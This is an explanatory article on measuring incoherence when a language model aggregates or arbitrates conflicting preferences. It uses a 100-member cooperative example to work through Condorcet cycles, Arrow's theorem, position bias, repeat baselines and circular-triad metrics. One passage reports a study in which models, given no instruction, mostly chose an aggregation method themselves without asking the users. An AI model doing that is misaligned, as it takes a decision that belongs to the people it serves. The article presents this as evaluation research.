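# Measuring incoherence when an AI system aggregates or arbitrates conflicting preferences

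## Preference profiles, majority cycles and the tasks of an AI arbiter

An AI arbiter is an AI system that people ask to describe, rank or decide between options they disagree about. Suppose a housing cooperative of 100 members can pay for one project: roof insulation (A), a bicycle store (B) or a playground (C). Every member ranks the three. The secretary pastes the rankings into a language model and asks which project the members want.

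The model's answers to requests like this can contradict one another. It may place A above B, B above C and C above A when the secretary asks about the projects two at a time, or it may change its verdict when she lists them in another order. An evaluator is often right to mark the model down for this. But a group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent, and a model that reports such a cycle has made no mistake. Much of the difficulty in measuring incoherence is in distinguishing the model's errors from cycles in the group's preferences.

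Researchers have begun to put such requests to models. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) places an AI agent between a chief executive who orders a halt to new model development and an engineer who asks to continue it. The agent can settle this conflict by recognising who has authority. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) studies a situation closer to the cooperative's, in which two users of equal rank rate five options and ask for one joint recommendation.

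### The 100-voter example

Of the cooperative's 100 members, 40 rank the projects A, B, C from best to worst, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, A, B. The full list of members' rankings is the preference profile. In the formal definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), each person's ranking must compare every pair of options and be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. All 100 members' rankings meet both requirements.

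Counting the members pair by pair gives three majorities.

| Pair | 40 members (A, B, C) | 35 members (B, C, A) | 25 members (C, A, B) | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins, 65 to 35 | 30 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B wins, 75 to 25 | 50 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C wins, 60 to 40 | 20 |

The margin is the number who prefer the winner of a pair minus the number who prefer the loser. The majority relation is the list of winners, one for each pair. Here it forms a majority cycle, also known as a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the paradox in 1785: majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head, and the cooperative has none, because each project loses to one of the others. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also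 counts an option that only ties with some rivals. That makes no difference here, since no pair is tied.)

The majority preferences are circular even though nobody's own preferences are, because each majority consists of different people. The 40 and the 25 prefer A to B, the 40 and the 35 prefer B to C, and the 35 and the 25 prefer C to A. Each bloc belongs to two of these majorities, but no member belongs to all three, because no ranking can place A above B, B above C and C above A.

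The same count limits how large the majorities in a cycle can be. A consistent person can agree with at most two of the three verdicts, so among 100 people the three majorities can add up to at most 200. In the cooperative, the majorities of 65, 75 and 60 add up to exactly 200. So in any cycle of three options, at least one majority is no larger than two thirds. In the usual textbook version of Condorcet's paradox, which has three equal blocs, each majority is exactly two thirds.

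The blocs need not be equal in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a paper on training language models from annotators' judgements, gives three such blocs arbitrary weights and shows that the paradox occurs when each has less than half of the total. The table shows why, because exactly one bloc opposes each verdict, and the verdict stands as long as that bloc is a minority. If 11 members of the 35-member bloc switched to the ranking A, B, C, the bloc with that ranking would have 51 members. A would then beat C by 51 to 49 and B by 76 to 24, ending the cycle.

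We can also see the cycle by writing each person's ranking as a grid of +1s and −1s, with one entry per pair, and adding the grids. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) does this for three raters with the same rankings as the cooperative's blocs. Each grid describes a consistent ranking, but their sum describes a cycle. With the cooperative's weights, the entries in the sum are the margins in the table: 40 − 35 + 25 = 30 for A against B, 40 + 35 − 25 = 50 for B against C, and −40 + 35 + 25 = 20 for C against A.

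No set of scores, one number per option, can reproduce this pattern. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C, but 60 members prefer C to A. This matters for language models because developers commonly train them with a reward model, which gives each candidate answer a single number meant to represent what people prefer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proved that a reward model can represent a population's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. This result applies to the training signal and does not rule out a trained model correctly counting 100 rankings given in a prompt.

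### Arrow's theorem

A different procedure might do better than majority voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote down conditions that a good procedure should meet and asked which procedures meet them. The procedures he considered take in a preference profile and return a collective ranking. The now-standard form has five conditions.

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every profile that could possibly arise.
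- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows on every profile.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

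Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and three options. Pairwise majority voting violates the social ordering condition, as the cooperative's profile shows.

A model that takes only rankings as input and returns one definite collective ranking for any profile meets the theorem's conditions of unrestricted domain and social ordering, so it must break at least one of the other three. Overriding a unanimous group or always siding with one person would be hard to defend, which leaves independence. The Borda count violates independence. With three options, each ranking awards two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. The cooperative's totals are 110 for B, 105 for A and 85 for C. Suppose the 35 members who rank B, C, A change their rankings to B, A, C. They still prefer B to A, but A now has 140 points and overtakes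 B, which still has 110. An evaluator who saw a model reverse its verdict on A and B might log an error, even though the model had applied a respectable rule correctly.

The theorem's conditions do not conflict when there are only two options. Kenneth May showed in 1952 that majority rule is then the only procedure that handles every profile, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes in the vote. With three or more options, many profiles still give a majority ranking without cycles. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always happens when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options can be ordered along a line, for example by cost, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. With three options on such a line, nobody ranks the middle one last.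 The cooperative members' preferences are not single-peaked, because each project is some bloc's last choice.

Arrow's procedures also use only rankings. If people grade the options instead ("good", "acceptable", "poor"), ordering the options by their median grade satisfies versions of all five conditions, at least for an odd number of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people may differ widely in how readily they award a "good", the grades hold no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result holds. Numerical measures of how much each person wants an option help only if one person's numbers are comparable with another's.

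The political scientist William Riker read the theorem as a proof that there is no coherent will of the people for democracy to carry out, but Amartya Sen read it as a sign that rankings contain too little information to be the basis for social decisions. Sen's reading suggests a next step for the cooperative's secretary, who can ask the members how much the projects matter to them.

### What the arbiter has to produce

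When the secretary asks which project the members want, she may be asking the model to report what the population prefers (a description task) or to pick one project for the population (a choice task). The answer she expects could be the pairwise majorities, one collective ranking, a single project, or a statement that the members can issue together.

An arbiter can calculate the pairwise majorities exactly. Sixty-five members prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A, so no project beats both of the others. An arbiter that reports these results has described the majority relation completely, and anyone can check them with a spreadsheet.

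A collective ranking has no such answer, because each of the six strict rankings of three projects contradicts at least one majority. The order A, B, C goes against the 60 who prefer C to A; B, C, A goes against the 65 who prefer A to B; and C, A, B goes against the 75 who prefer B to C. The other three orders contradict two majorities each. One could override the majority with the smallest margin, which gives A, B, C, or count Borda points, which gives B, A, C, but the profile does not determine which principle to use.

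Majority preferences also don't determine which single project to pick. If the arbiter picks A, 60 members would rather have C; if it picks B, 65 would rather have A; and if it picks C, 75 would rather have B. Some rules select a winner from a cycle, but someone has to adopt one of them.

Du's experiment measured how models behave when nobody has adopted a rule. It used two rules. One picks the option with the highest sum of the users' ratings, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest, so that neither user ends up very unhappy. In one test case, a user rated options A to E at 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the other user rated them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. The first rule picks C, whose ratings add up to 10, while the second picks D, which both users rated 4. Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 1,200 profiles with this kind of conflict, half of them synthetic and half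 built on real film ratings.

When the users left open who should decide how to combine their ratings, the three models named a single option in 93.3, 97.9 and 96.1 per cent of cases. Each model applied both rules without error when told which to use, so inability does not explain this. The models could also recognise that there was a choice to make. When the users told them not to settle the trade-off themselves, they almost never committed to an option, and in nearly every case they set out which approach led to which option and asked the users to choose. Without that instruction, they mostly chose a method without asking, and not always the same one. On the case above, with the users' permission to choose a method, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. Two people cannot form a majority cycle, because a majority of two is both of them. Disagreement in general therefore creates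 the need for a rule, and cycles are its starkest form.

Writing a joint statement is a different task again, because the members have ranked three projects but have not said which sentences they would sign. An arbiter can work out from the profile that 75 members rank the bicycle store above the playground, and that there is no pair of projects on which all 100 agree. The cooperative has to set a threshold to decide whether 75 is enough for a text that begins "We, the members, believe". The arbiter could accurately write "A majority of members prefer the bicycle store to the playground" without such a threshold.

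### Where a contradiction can come from

Suppose the secretary asks about each pair in a separate session and tells the model to answer with one letter. The model returns A over B, B over C, and C over A. The cycle could have come from the population, the model's own processing, or a question that forces a single answer where the profile has none. Each of the following profiles would allow this cycle.

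| Preference profile | Majority relation | How the cycle arises |
|---|---|---|
| 40 rank A, B, C; 35 rank B, C, A; 25 rank C, A, B | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | The model counts correctly and reports the population's cycle |
| 60 rank A, B, C; 40 rank C, B, A | A beats B, B beats C, A beats C | The model gets the pair C and A wrong |
| 50 rank C, A, B; 50 rank B, C, A | A ties with B, B ties with C, C beats A | The model counts correctly but has to break two ties |

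In the row with 60 and 40 members, the error comes from the model. It may be random noise. Du repeated an identical prompt on 250 conflict profiles and found that the chosen option changed in 8.0 per cent of cases for GPT, 20.4 per cent for Claude and 10.0 per cent for Qwen. The error may also have a structure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a single model's forced pairwise choices as the product of several competing orderings, each internally consistent. Suppose a model compares A and B using the ordering A, B, C, and compares C and A using the ordering B, C, A. Both orderings put B above C, so its verdicts form a cycle whichever one it uses for B and C. The paper covers a model's own preferences, so it explains an arbiter's cycle only if the arbiter's preferences affect how it reads the members' rankings.

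In the evenly split cooperative, the instruction to answer with one letter causes the cycle. There is no majority either way between A and B or between B and C. A model that breaks each tie at random will choose A over B and B over C one time in four, which forms a cycle with the true majority for C over A. This cycle would not have appeared if the secretary had allowed "neither" as an answer. Forced answers can also conflict in the original 40/35/25 profile. A model that counts Borda points answers B when asked for the best project overall, while a model that uses majority vote answers A when asked to choose between A and B. Each answer is defensible, but together they look like a contradiction.

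The three letters are the same in every row of the table. To tell the rows apart, an evaluator has to know the profile, allow the model to report a tie, and ask the same question more than once.

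## Testing whether order and wording change the verdict

Suppose the secretary asks whether the members prefer the roof insulation (A) or the bicycle store (B), and the model answers B. The rankings give A a majority of 65 to 35, so the answer is wrong. She cannot tell from one answer whether the model miscounted at random, tends to pick whichever project comes second, or reacted to a phrase in her question. To find out, she has to change one feature of the prompt at a time and run every version more than once.

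### Preparing the prompts

Her base prompt contains the 100 rankings, one pair of projects and a question, and it allows "neither" as an answer. She makes four kinds of variant from it.

- Swapped order: the two projects trade places and everything else stays the same.
- New labels: she assigns labels to the projects at random. If the project in the first slot were always "Option 1", a tendency to answer "1" would look the same as a tendency to pick the first slot.
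- Shuffled members: the 100 rankings appear in a different order, in case the model gives extra weight to the top or bottom of a long list.
- New wording: she rephrases the question in several ways that should mean the same.

Four rewordings, each in both orders, give her eight prompts per pair. She runs each prompt 20 times, for a total of 480 runs across the three pairs. She records every answer by project name (e.g. "insulation") because "the first one" refers to a different project once the order is swapped.

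The 20 runs of each prompt must be identical so that they measure only random variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better, for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for the same question. But Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers across the 50 runs, so this figure mixes order effects with random variation. The median question had 4 per cent dissenting verdicts for one model and 6 per cent for the other, but more than a quarter of the questions had over 20 per cent. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the 50-run verdict.

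Most research on order effects concerns models that judge texts in this way. It doesn't involve members' rankings, so it gives little idea of how much the order of those rankings would affect the verdict.

### Order reversals and position bias

Two numbers describe the effect of swapping the options.

Order-reversal rate = pairs for which the chosen option changes after a swap ÷ all pairs tested

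Position bias = share of verdicts for the first slot − share of verdicts for the second slot, over both orders

For a single pair, let *p*₁ be the probability that the model picks A when A comes first, and *p*₂ the probability that it picks A when A comes second. If there are no ties, the position bias is *p*₁ − *p*₂. A model that picks A 90 per cent of the time when A comes first and 70 per cent of the time when A comes second has a position bias of 0.2.

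A model can reverse many verdicts and still have no overall position bias, because reversals towards the first slot can cancel out reversals towards the second. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies with a model's judgements, found reversal rates of 8.8 per cent in one study and 8.5 per cent in another. The model favoured the second statement by 0.036 on the probability scale in one of these studies and had almost no lean (0.003) in the other. Identical requests gave the same winner 98.6 per cent of the time, so random variation accounts for little of either reversal rate.

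The direction of position bias may differ between tasks. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer in the first slot on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare summaries in both orders. When GPT-4o-mini chose the same slot in both orders, it chose the second 91 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in 794 of 795 such cases. An evaluator therefore has to measure position bias on the arbiter's own task.

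When the secretary lists all three projects at once, she needs a measure that works for three slots. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses a chi-square test to compare how often a model picks each slot against an even split. It measures the strength of the bias with Cramér's V = √(χ² / (*N*(*n* − 1))), where *N* is the number of verdicts and *n* the number of slots. V runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when the model always picks the same slot. Suppose she uses each of the six possible orders 50 times, and the model picks the first slot 150 times, the second 90 times and the third 60 times. An even split would be 100 each, so χ² is 42 and V is about 0.26.

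### The repeat baseline

A model that picks A with probability 0.9 regardless of order will give different answers on two runs 18 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If the secretary swapped the projects between those runs, she would record an order-reversal rate of 18 per cent even though order has no effect. The repeat baseline is how often two runs of the identical prompt give different answers, and only a reversal rate above it is evidence of an order effect.

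An order effect raises the chance of a reversal by exactly (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² above the average rate at which identical runs disagree. The chance of a reversal is *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁), while two identical runs disagree with probability 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) in one order and 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) in the other. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the reversal rate is 34 per cent and the average baseline is 30 per cent. A 20-point shift in the model's choices therefore adds only 4 points to the reversal rate, which is a good reason to run each order many times and estimate *p*₁ and *p*₂ directly.

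A model can have a low baseline and still be biased, because one that always picks the first slot gives perfectly repeatable answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges and measured position bias as how far the first slot's share of picks was from one half. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had repeat reliability above 0.95, yet they had the largest position biases in the group, at 0.192 and 0.125. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4, also a newer model, scored 0.083.

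Rewordings need a baseline too. One way to score them is to take every possible pair of wordings.

Paraphrase agreement = pairs of wordings that give the same verdict ÷ all pairs of wordings

If four of five wordings yield A and one yields B, six of the ten pairs match and the agreement is 0.6. But if a model picked A 80 per cent of the time under a single fixed wording, its verdicts would match in only 68 per cent of pairs of runs. Five verdicts, one per wording, are therefore not enough to distinguish an effect of wording from random variation between runs. The secretary can instead run each wording several times and compare the majority verdicts. Yagubyan did this with two templates for ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 25 per cent of cases.

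### Du's test with restaurants and travel

Du repeated identical prompts on 250 conflict profiles, with the options described abstractly. Du also presented the same ratings as a choice between restaurants and as a choice about travel. The identical repeats serve as a baseline for the effect of presentation. The table gives the share of profiles for which the chosen option changed.

| Model | Identical prompt | Restaurants | Travel |
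|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.0% | 17.6% | 14.4% |

Claude's restaurant figure is slightly below its baseline for identical prompts, while GPT's is 7.2 points above its baseline and Qwen's is 7.6 points above. Without the baselines, Claude would look like the model most affected by presentation.

With 250 profiles, chance could still explain part of these differences. If we treat the rates as independent samples, a rough 95 per cent interval for GPT's excess with restaurants runs from 1.6 to 12.8 points, and for Qwen's from 1.6 to 13.6. With travel, the interval for GPT's excess (6.8 points) also excludes zero, but those for Qwen's (4.4) and Claude's (3.6) do not. A paired test would be more exact, since every figure comes from the same profiles. Making six comparisons also increases the risk of a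 false positive, so the evidence for an effect on GPT and Qwen is moderate.

Claude's result doesn't rule out an effect of presentation. The baseline comes only from the abstract prompt, so if Claude's answers vary less from run to run with restaurants, the baseline could hide a real shift in its choices. Even if presentation has no effect, a pair of users who ask Claude the same thing twice will get a different recommendation one time in five.

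### Negated questions and error rates

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, tested ten models, now several generations old, on three kinds of consistency: transitivity (the absence of cycles), commutativity and negation invariance. Commutativity is the share of pairs for which the verdict stays the same when the two items are swapped, or one minus the order-reversal rate. The models scored between 52.8 and 78.1 per cent on this measure when asked directly which of two summaries was more coherent. The best model reached 91.9 per cent on the more factual question of the order in which events happened.

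To measure negation invariance, the evaluator asks which of two items is better, then which is worse, and counts how often the answers are opposites, as they should be. Llama-3-8B kept its verdict on the summaries in 76.1 per cent of order swaps but gave opposite answers to negated questions only 48.9 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B on a cleaned-up set of comparisons, its commutativity rose from 70.2 to 91.2 per cent, but its negation invariance fell from 63.8 to 60.8 per cent. Training with examples of negated questions raised negation invariance to 87.9 per cent.

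These scores include random variation. Liu and colleagues separately measured how often a model repeated its answer when asked the same question again, but did not adjust these scores for it. A commutativity of 70 per cent therefore does not mean that order changed the verdict in all of the other 30 per cent of cases.

Negation is a fair test of an arbiter comparing two projects, because if more members prefer A to B, then fewer prefer B to A. Rankings of three or more options are harder to judge. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) asked five models to rank four answers from best to worst and then from worst to best. The two rankings matched completely in only 28 to 45 per cent of cases. Those were exam questions with correct answers, but in the cooperative a mismatch could come from two accurate counts. Ordering the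 projects by first places gives A (40), B (35), C (25). C also has the most last places (40), followed by A (35) and B (25), so a model that ranked from the bottom up by last places would produce the order B, A, C.

Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, proposed a way to estimate how often a model is wrong from its order reversals, without an answer key. Suppose one text in each pair really is better, and the model picks the wrong one with probability *e* in either order. The verdict changes after a swap when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, so the order-reversal rate is 2*e*(1 − *e*). Error rates of 10 per cent and 90 per cent both produce 18 per cent reversals, because a model that is usually wrong also tends to pick the same text in both orders. Li rules out the higher rate by assuming that the error rate is at most one half.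 The secretary doesn't need this assumption for a description task, because she can count the rankings.

Li estimated the error rate with simulations rather than by solving that equation. The method scores each text by its wins minus losses, measures how far the scores fall from those of an error-free ranking, and looks for the simulated error rate that produces the same deviation. For GPT-4.1 mini comparing 100 short poems, the best fit was 13.0 per cent. Yet about 39 per cent of the verdicts reversed, which by the equation implies an error rate of about 26.5 per cent. Under Li's assumptions, the reversal rate can never be more than twice the error rate, but here it is three times the fitted rate. A likely reason is that reversals cluster among poems of similar quality, where they barely change the ranking, in which case no single error rate would describe the model.

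Li also fitted a separate error rate for each slot. GPT-4.1 mini made more errors when the better poem came first (15.5 per cent) than when it came second (10.0 per cent), so it slightly favoured the second slot. On paragraphs of random words, all six models Li tested had error rates between 20 and 50 per cent, but "error" means little when neither option is better, as with these paragraphs or two projects with 50 supporters each.

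### Rewording a moral conflict

The secretary can check any pairwise answer by counting, but many conflicts people bring to a model are stories told by one side. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 such stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

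Another model then rewrote each story in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the point of view, such as by retelling the story in the third person. The other six added persuasive cues, such as a remark that most people had taken the narrator's side. The table shows how often the verdict on a rewritten story differed from the most common verdict in three runs of the original. It also shows how often those three runs did not all give the same verdict.

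| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive cues | Original runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have effects largely within the range of random variation, while changes of viewpoint clearly exceed it. The conclusion about viewpoint is well supported. The one about surface edits is too generous to the models, because the last column measures something different from the others. Take a model that gives one verdict 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. Three runs will fail to agree in 27 per cent of cases, but a single new run will differ from the most common of the three in only about 12 per cent.

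With two possible verdicts, random variation alone would change the verdict at one third to two thirds of the rate in the last column. For GPT-4.1 that is at most 2.6 per cent, but the observed rate was 7.3 per cent. By the same calculation, Claude and Qwen also exceed their baselines, and only DeepSeek's changes are within the range of chance. The study allowed five verdicts, which would somewhat raise the expected rate in the most unsettled cases, so the result for Qwen, which exceeds its baseline by about one percentage point, is uncertain.

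Changing the instructions had effects as large as changing the viewpoint. On 100 unedited stories, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system message, where developers usually put them, changed 22.5 per cent. These 100 stories contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were much less stable than verdicts that blamed the other party, so repeated runs probably disagreed more often on this sample than on all 2,939 stories. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because moving the instructions into the system message changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts, ten times the share of stories on which its repeated runs disagreed.

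### Should a surface change ever alter the verdict?

On a description task with a clear majority, changing the order or labels should not change the answer. Sixty-five members prefer A to B no matter how the secretary lists the projects, so if two versions of her prompt produce different answers, at least one is wrong.

This reasoning does not carry over to ties, or to a choice between options that different rules favour. It is fine for an arbiter that settles an even split by drawing lots to change its verdict from run to run, but the probability of each verdict should stay the same. If the insulation wins half the time when she lists it first, it should win half the time when she lists it second. If it wins more often in the first slot, whoever types the list can influence the result.

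Rewording raises a different problem, because a paraphrase can change the question. The answer to "Do more members rank A above B, or B above A?" is A. But a model could reasonably answer "Which of A and B has more support overall?" by counting Borda points, which put B ahead. An evaluator who treated these questions as equivalent would penalise a model for answering both correctly.

In moral conflicts, it is harder to tell which changes in wording should leave the verdict unchanged. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features known to shift people's judgements, including how the outcome is framed, how emotional the story is and how close the people in it are to each other. Retelling a story in the third person may alter some of these. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict,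 but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly change how much agency, intent or social distance a reader perceives. Some of the changes in verdict after a shift of viewpoint may therefore be reasonable, but it is hard to say the same of those that followed from moving the instructions.

The persuasive cues change more than the wording, since they add information about the narrator. One man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. A human reader might also think less of him after reading that statement.

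### What averaging over both orders does

A common remedy for order effects is to ask in both orders and average the results. Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-RankFusion*, average the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. They assume that coming first raises or lowers an option's log-odds by a fixed amount. Averaging then cancels this amount, leaving the preference the model would have had without it. For the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the averaged log-odds give A a probability of 0.82.

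Averaging corrects the evaluator's figure but doesn't change the model, so a secretary who asks once still gets 0.9 or 0.7, depending on how she ordered the list. Averaging can also hide a serious fault. A model that always picks the first option chooses A in one order and B in the other, which averages to one half, the same as a model that is undecided between them. Some ranking systems record a tie whenever reversing the order reverses the verdict. For the cooperative, this would turn a 65 to 35 majority into a tie whenever position overrode the count. An evaluator who asked in only one order might instead find a cycle created by position bias.

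Changing the prompt can reduce the bias itself, but not reliably. Zeng and colleagues added an example showing that the same passage should win in either order. On a scale from −0.5 (towards the first slot) to 0.5 (towards the second), this moved Llama-3-70B from 0.46 to −0.03, but it moved GPT-4 from an almost neutral 0.04 to −0.40.

The effect of a remaining bias depends on how many comparisons feed into the result. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the scores built from the two orders correlated at 0.982 even though more than 8 per cent of individual verdicts flipped, because each score drew on many comparisons. The cooperative has only three pairs, so one wrong verdict can produce a Condorcet winner where there is none.

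## Counting cycles in pairwise verdicts

With three projects, the secretary can see at a glance whether a model's verdicts form a cycle. If the cooperative adds solar panels (D) and a workshop (E), the five projects make ten pairs, and a cycle is harder to spot. She can draw the verdicts as a directed graph, with a dot for each project and an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. If she can follow the arrows from a project back to itself, the verdicts contain a cycle.

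The table shows what two models might answer if she asked them about every pair.

| Project | Beats (first model) | Beats (second model) | Wins in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | B, D, E | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | C, D, E | 3 |
| C | D, E | A, D | 2 |
| D | E | E | 1 |
| E | A | C | 1 |

### Circular triads

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting circular triads, which are sets of three options whose verdicts form a cycle. The number of wins is enough to calculate the count. In any three options without a cycle, exactly one beats both of the others. An option with *s* wins does this in C(*s*, 2) triads, the number of ways to pick two of the options it beats. Subtracting all of these from the total number of triads leaves the circular ones:

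*d* = C(*n*, 3) − Σ C(*s*ᵢ, 2)

Here *n* is the number of options and *s*ᵢ is the number of wins for option *i*. Five options form ten triads. Both models' verdicts give win counts of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, so *d* = 10 − (3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 3 for each. In the first model's verdicts, the circular triads are {A, B, E}, {A, C, E} and {A, D, E}.

Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient of consistence, which is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible:

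Coefficient of consistence = 1 − *d* ÷ *d*max

The maximum, *d*max, is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 for an odd number of options and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 for an even number. For five options it is 5, so both models have a coefficient of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

That is worse than the average result of flipping a coin for every pair. Three coin flips have eight equally likely outcomes, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. On average, then, one triad in four is circular, or 2.5 of the ten here, which gives an average coefficient of 0.5. Because this average depends on the number of options, a coefficient means little unless the evaluator also reports the chance level. The average is 3/(*n* + 1) for odd *n* and 3/(*n* + 2) for even *n*, so it is 0.75 for three options but only 0.25 for ten.

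The statistical package eba has a function, *circular*, that does these calculations. Its documentation includes an example from the 1940 paper in which a dog chose between six foods. The dog's choices contained five circular triads out of a maximum of eight, giving a coefficient of 0.375. The documentation describes this as "moderate consistency", but random choices would also produce five circular triads on average.

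A high coefficient can also be misleading. If the secretary lists each pair of projects in alphabetical order, a model that always picks the first one will rank them A, B, C, D, E and score a perfect 1. If she randomises the order within each pair, the same model will do no better than the coin.

### How far the verdicts are from a ranking

The two models in the table have the same number of circular triads, but the first is closer to a consistent ranking. All three of its triads come from one verdict, E over A. Reversing that verdict gives the ranking A, B, C, D, E. The second model needs two reversals. Its triads A, B, C and C, D, E have no pair in common, so no single reversal can break both. Reversing C over A and E over C produces the same ranking.

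Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified counting triads only by its simplicity and convenience. The usual alternative, often called Slater's index, is the smallest number of verdicts that one would have to reverse to remove every cycle. For the dog it is two, because reversing its choice of apple over meat breaks four of the five triads and one more reversal breaks the fifth. With five options, a computer can try all 120 rankings to find the one that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Long lists have too many rankings to try, so evaluators often have to approximate the index.

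Liu and colleagues scored transitivity on larger subsets of options. Their measure, *s*tran(*K*), is the share of subsets of *K* options that contain no cycle, estimated from up to 1,000 random subsets. In the table, both models score 0.7 on subsets of three. On subsets of four, the first scores 0.4 and the second 0.2, so this measure also distinguishes the models.

Cycles are harder to avoid in larger subsets. Coin flips produce no cycle in 75 per cent of triads but in only 12 per cent of sets of five, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible combinations of verdicts on five items form a ranking. When Liu and colleagues asked ten models directly which of two summaries was more coherent, between 82.5 and 96.2 per cent of the sets of five contained no cycle. These rates are far above chance, but a model can avoid cycles and still give unreliable verdicts. Mistral-7B scored 95.1 per cent, yet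 it kept its verdict only 59.9 per cent of the time when the order of the two summaries was swapped.

Larger subsets also matter when some comparisons are missing. If the secretary has asked about every pair, any longer cycle implies at least one circular triad. But if she has asked only four questions and the answers are A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, the four projects form a cycle that checking triads would miss, because every triad lacks a comparison.

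### Splitting the margins into a ranking and a cycle

All these measures treat a majority of 51 to 49 like one of 99 to 1. In the 100-voter example, the three majorities form one circular triad. Reversing any one of them removes the cycle, so Slater's index is 1 and does not indicate which to reverse. Weighting each reversal by its margin favors reversing the smallest majority, C over A, which gives the ranking A, B, C.

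HodgeRank, which Jiang and colleagues described in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2011), instead divides every margin into two parts. It gives each option a score and predicts the margin between two options from the difference in their scores. It chooses the scores by least squares to fit the margins as closely as possible. The predicted margin is the ranking part, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

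If every pair has a margin and all pairs count equally, an option's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of options, with defeats counted as negative margins. For the cooperative, A scores (30 − 20)/3 = 3.3, B scores (50 − 30)/3 = 6.7 and C scores (20 − 50)/3 = −10.

| Pair | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 30 | −3.3 | 33.3 |
| B over C | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
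| C over A | 20 | −13.3 | 33.3 |

The size of each part is the sum of its squared values. The cyclic part accounts for 3,333 out of 3,800, or 88 per cent, so a ranking explains very little of the cooperative's majorities. The remaining part gives the ranking B, A, C, which is the Borda order. An evaluator who wants to measure how far a model is from "the" underlying ranking therefore has to choose between this order and A, B, C.

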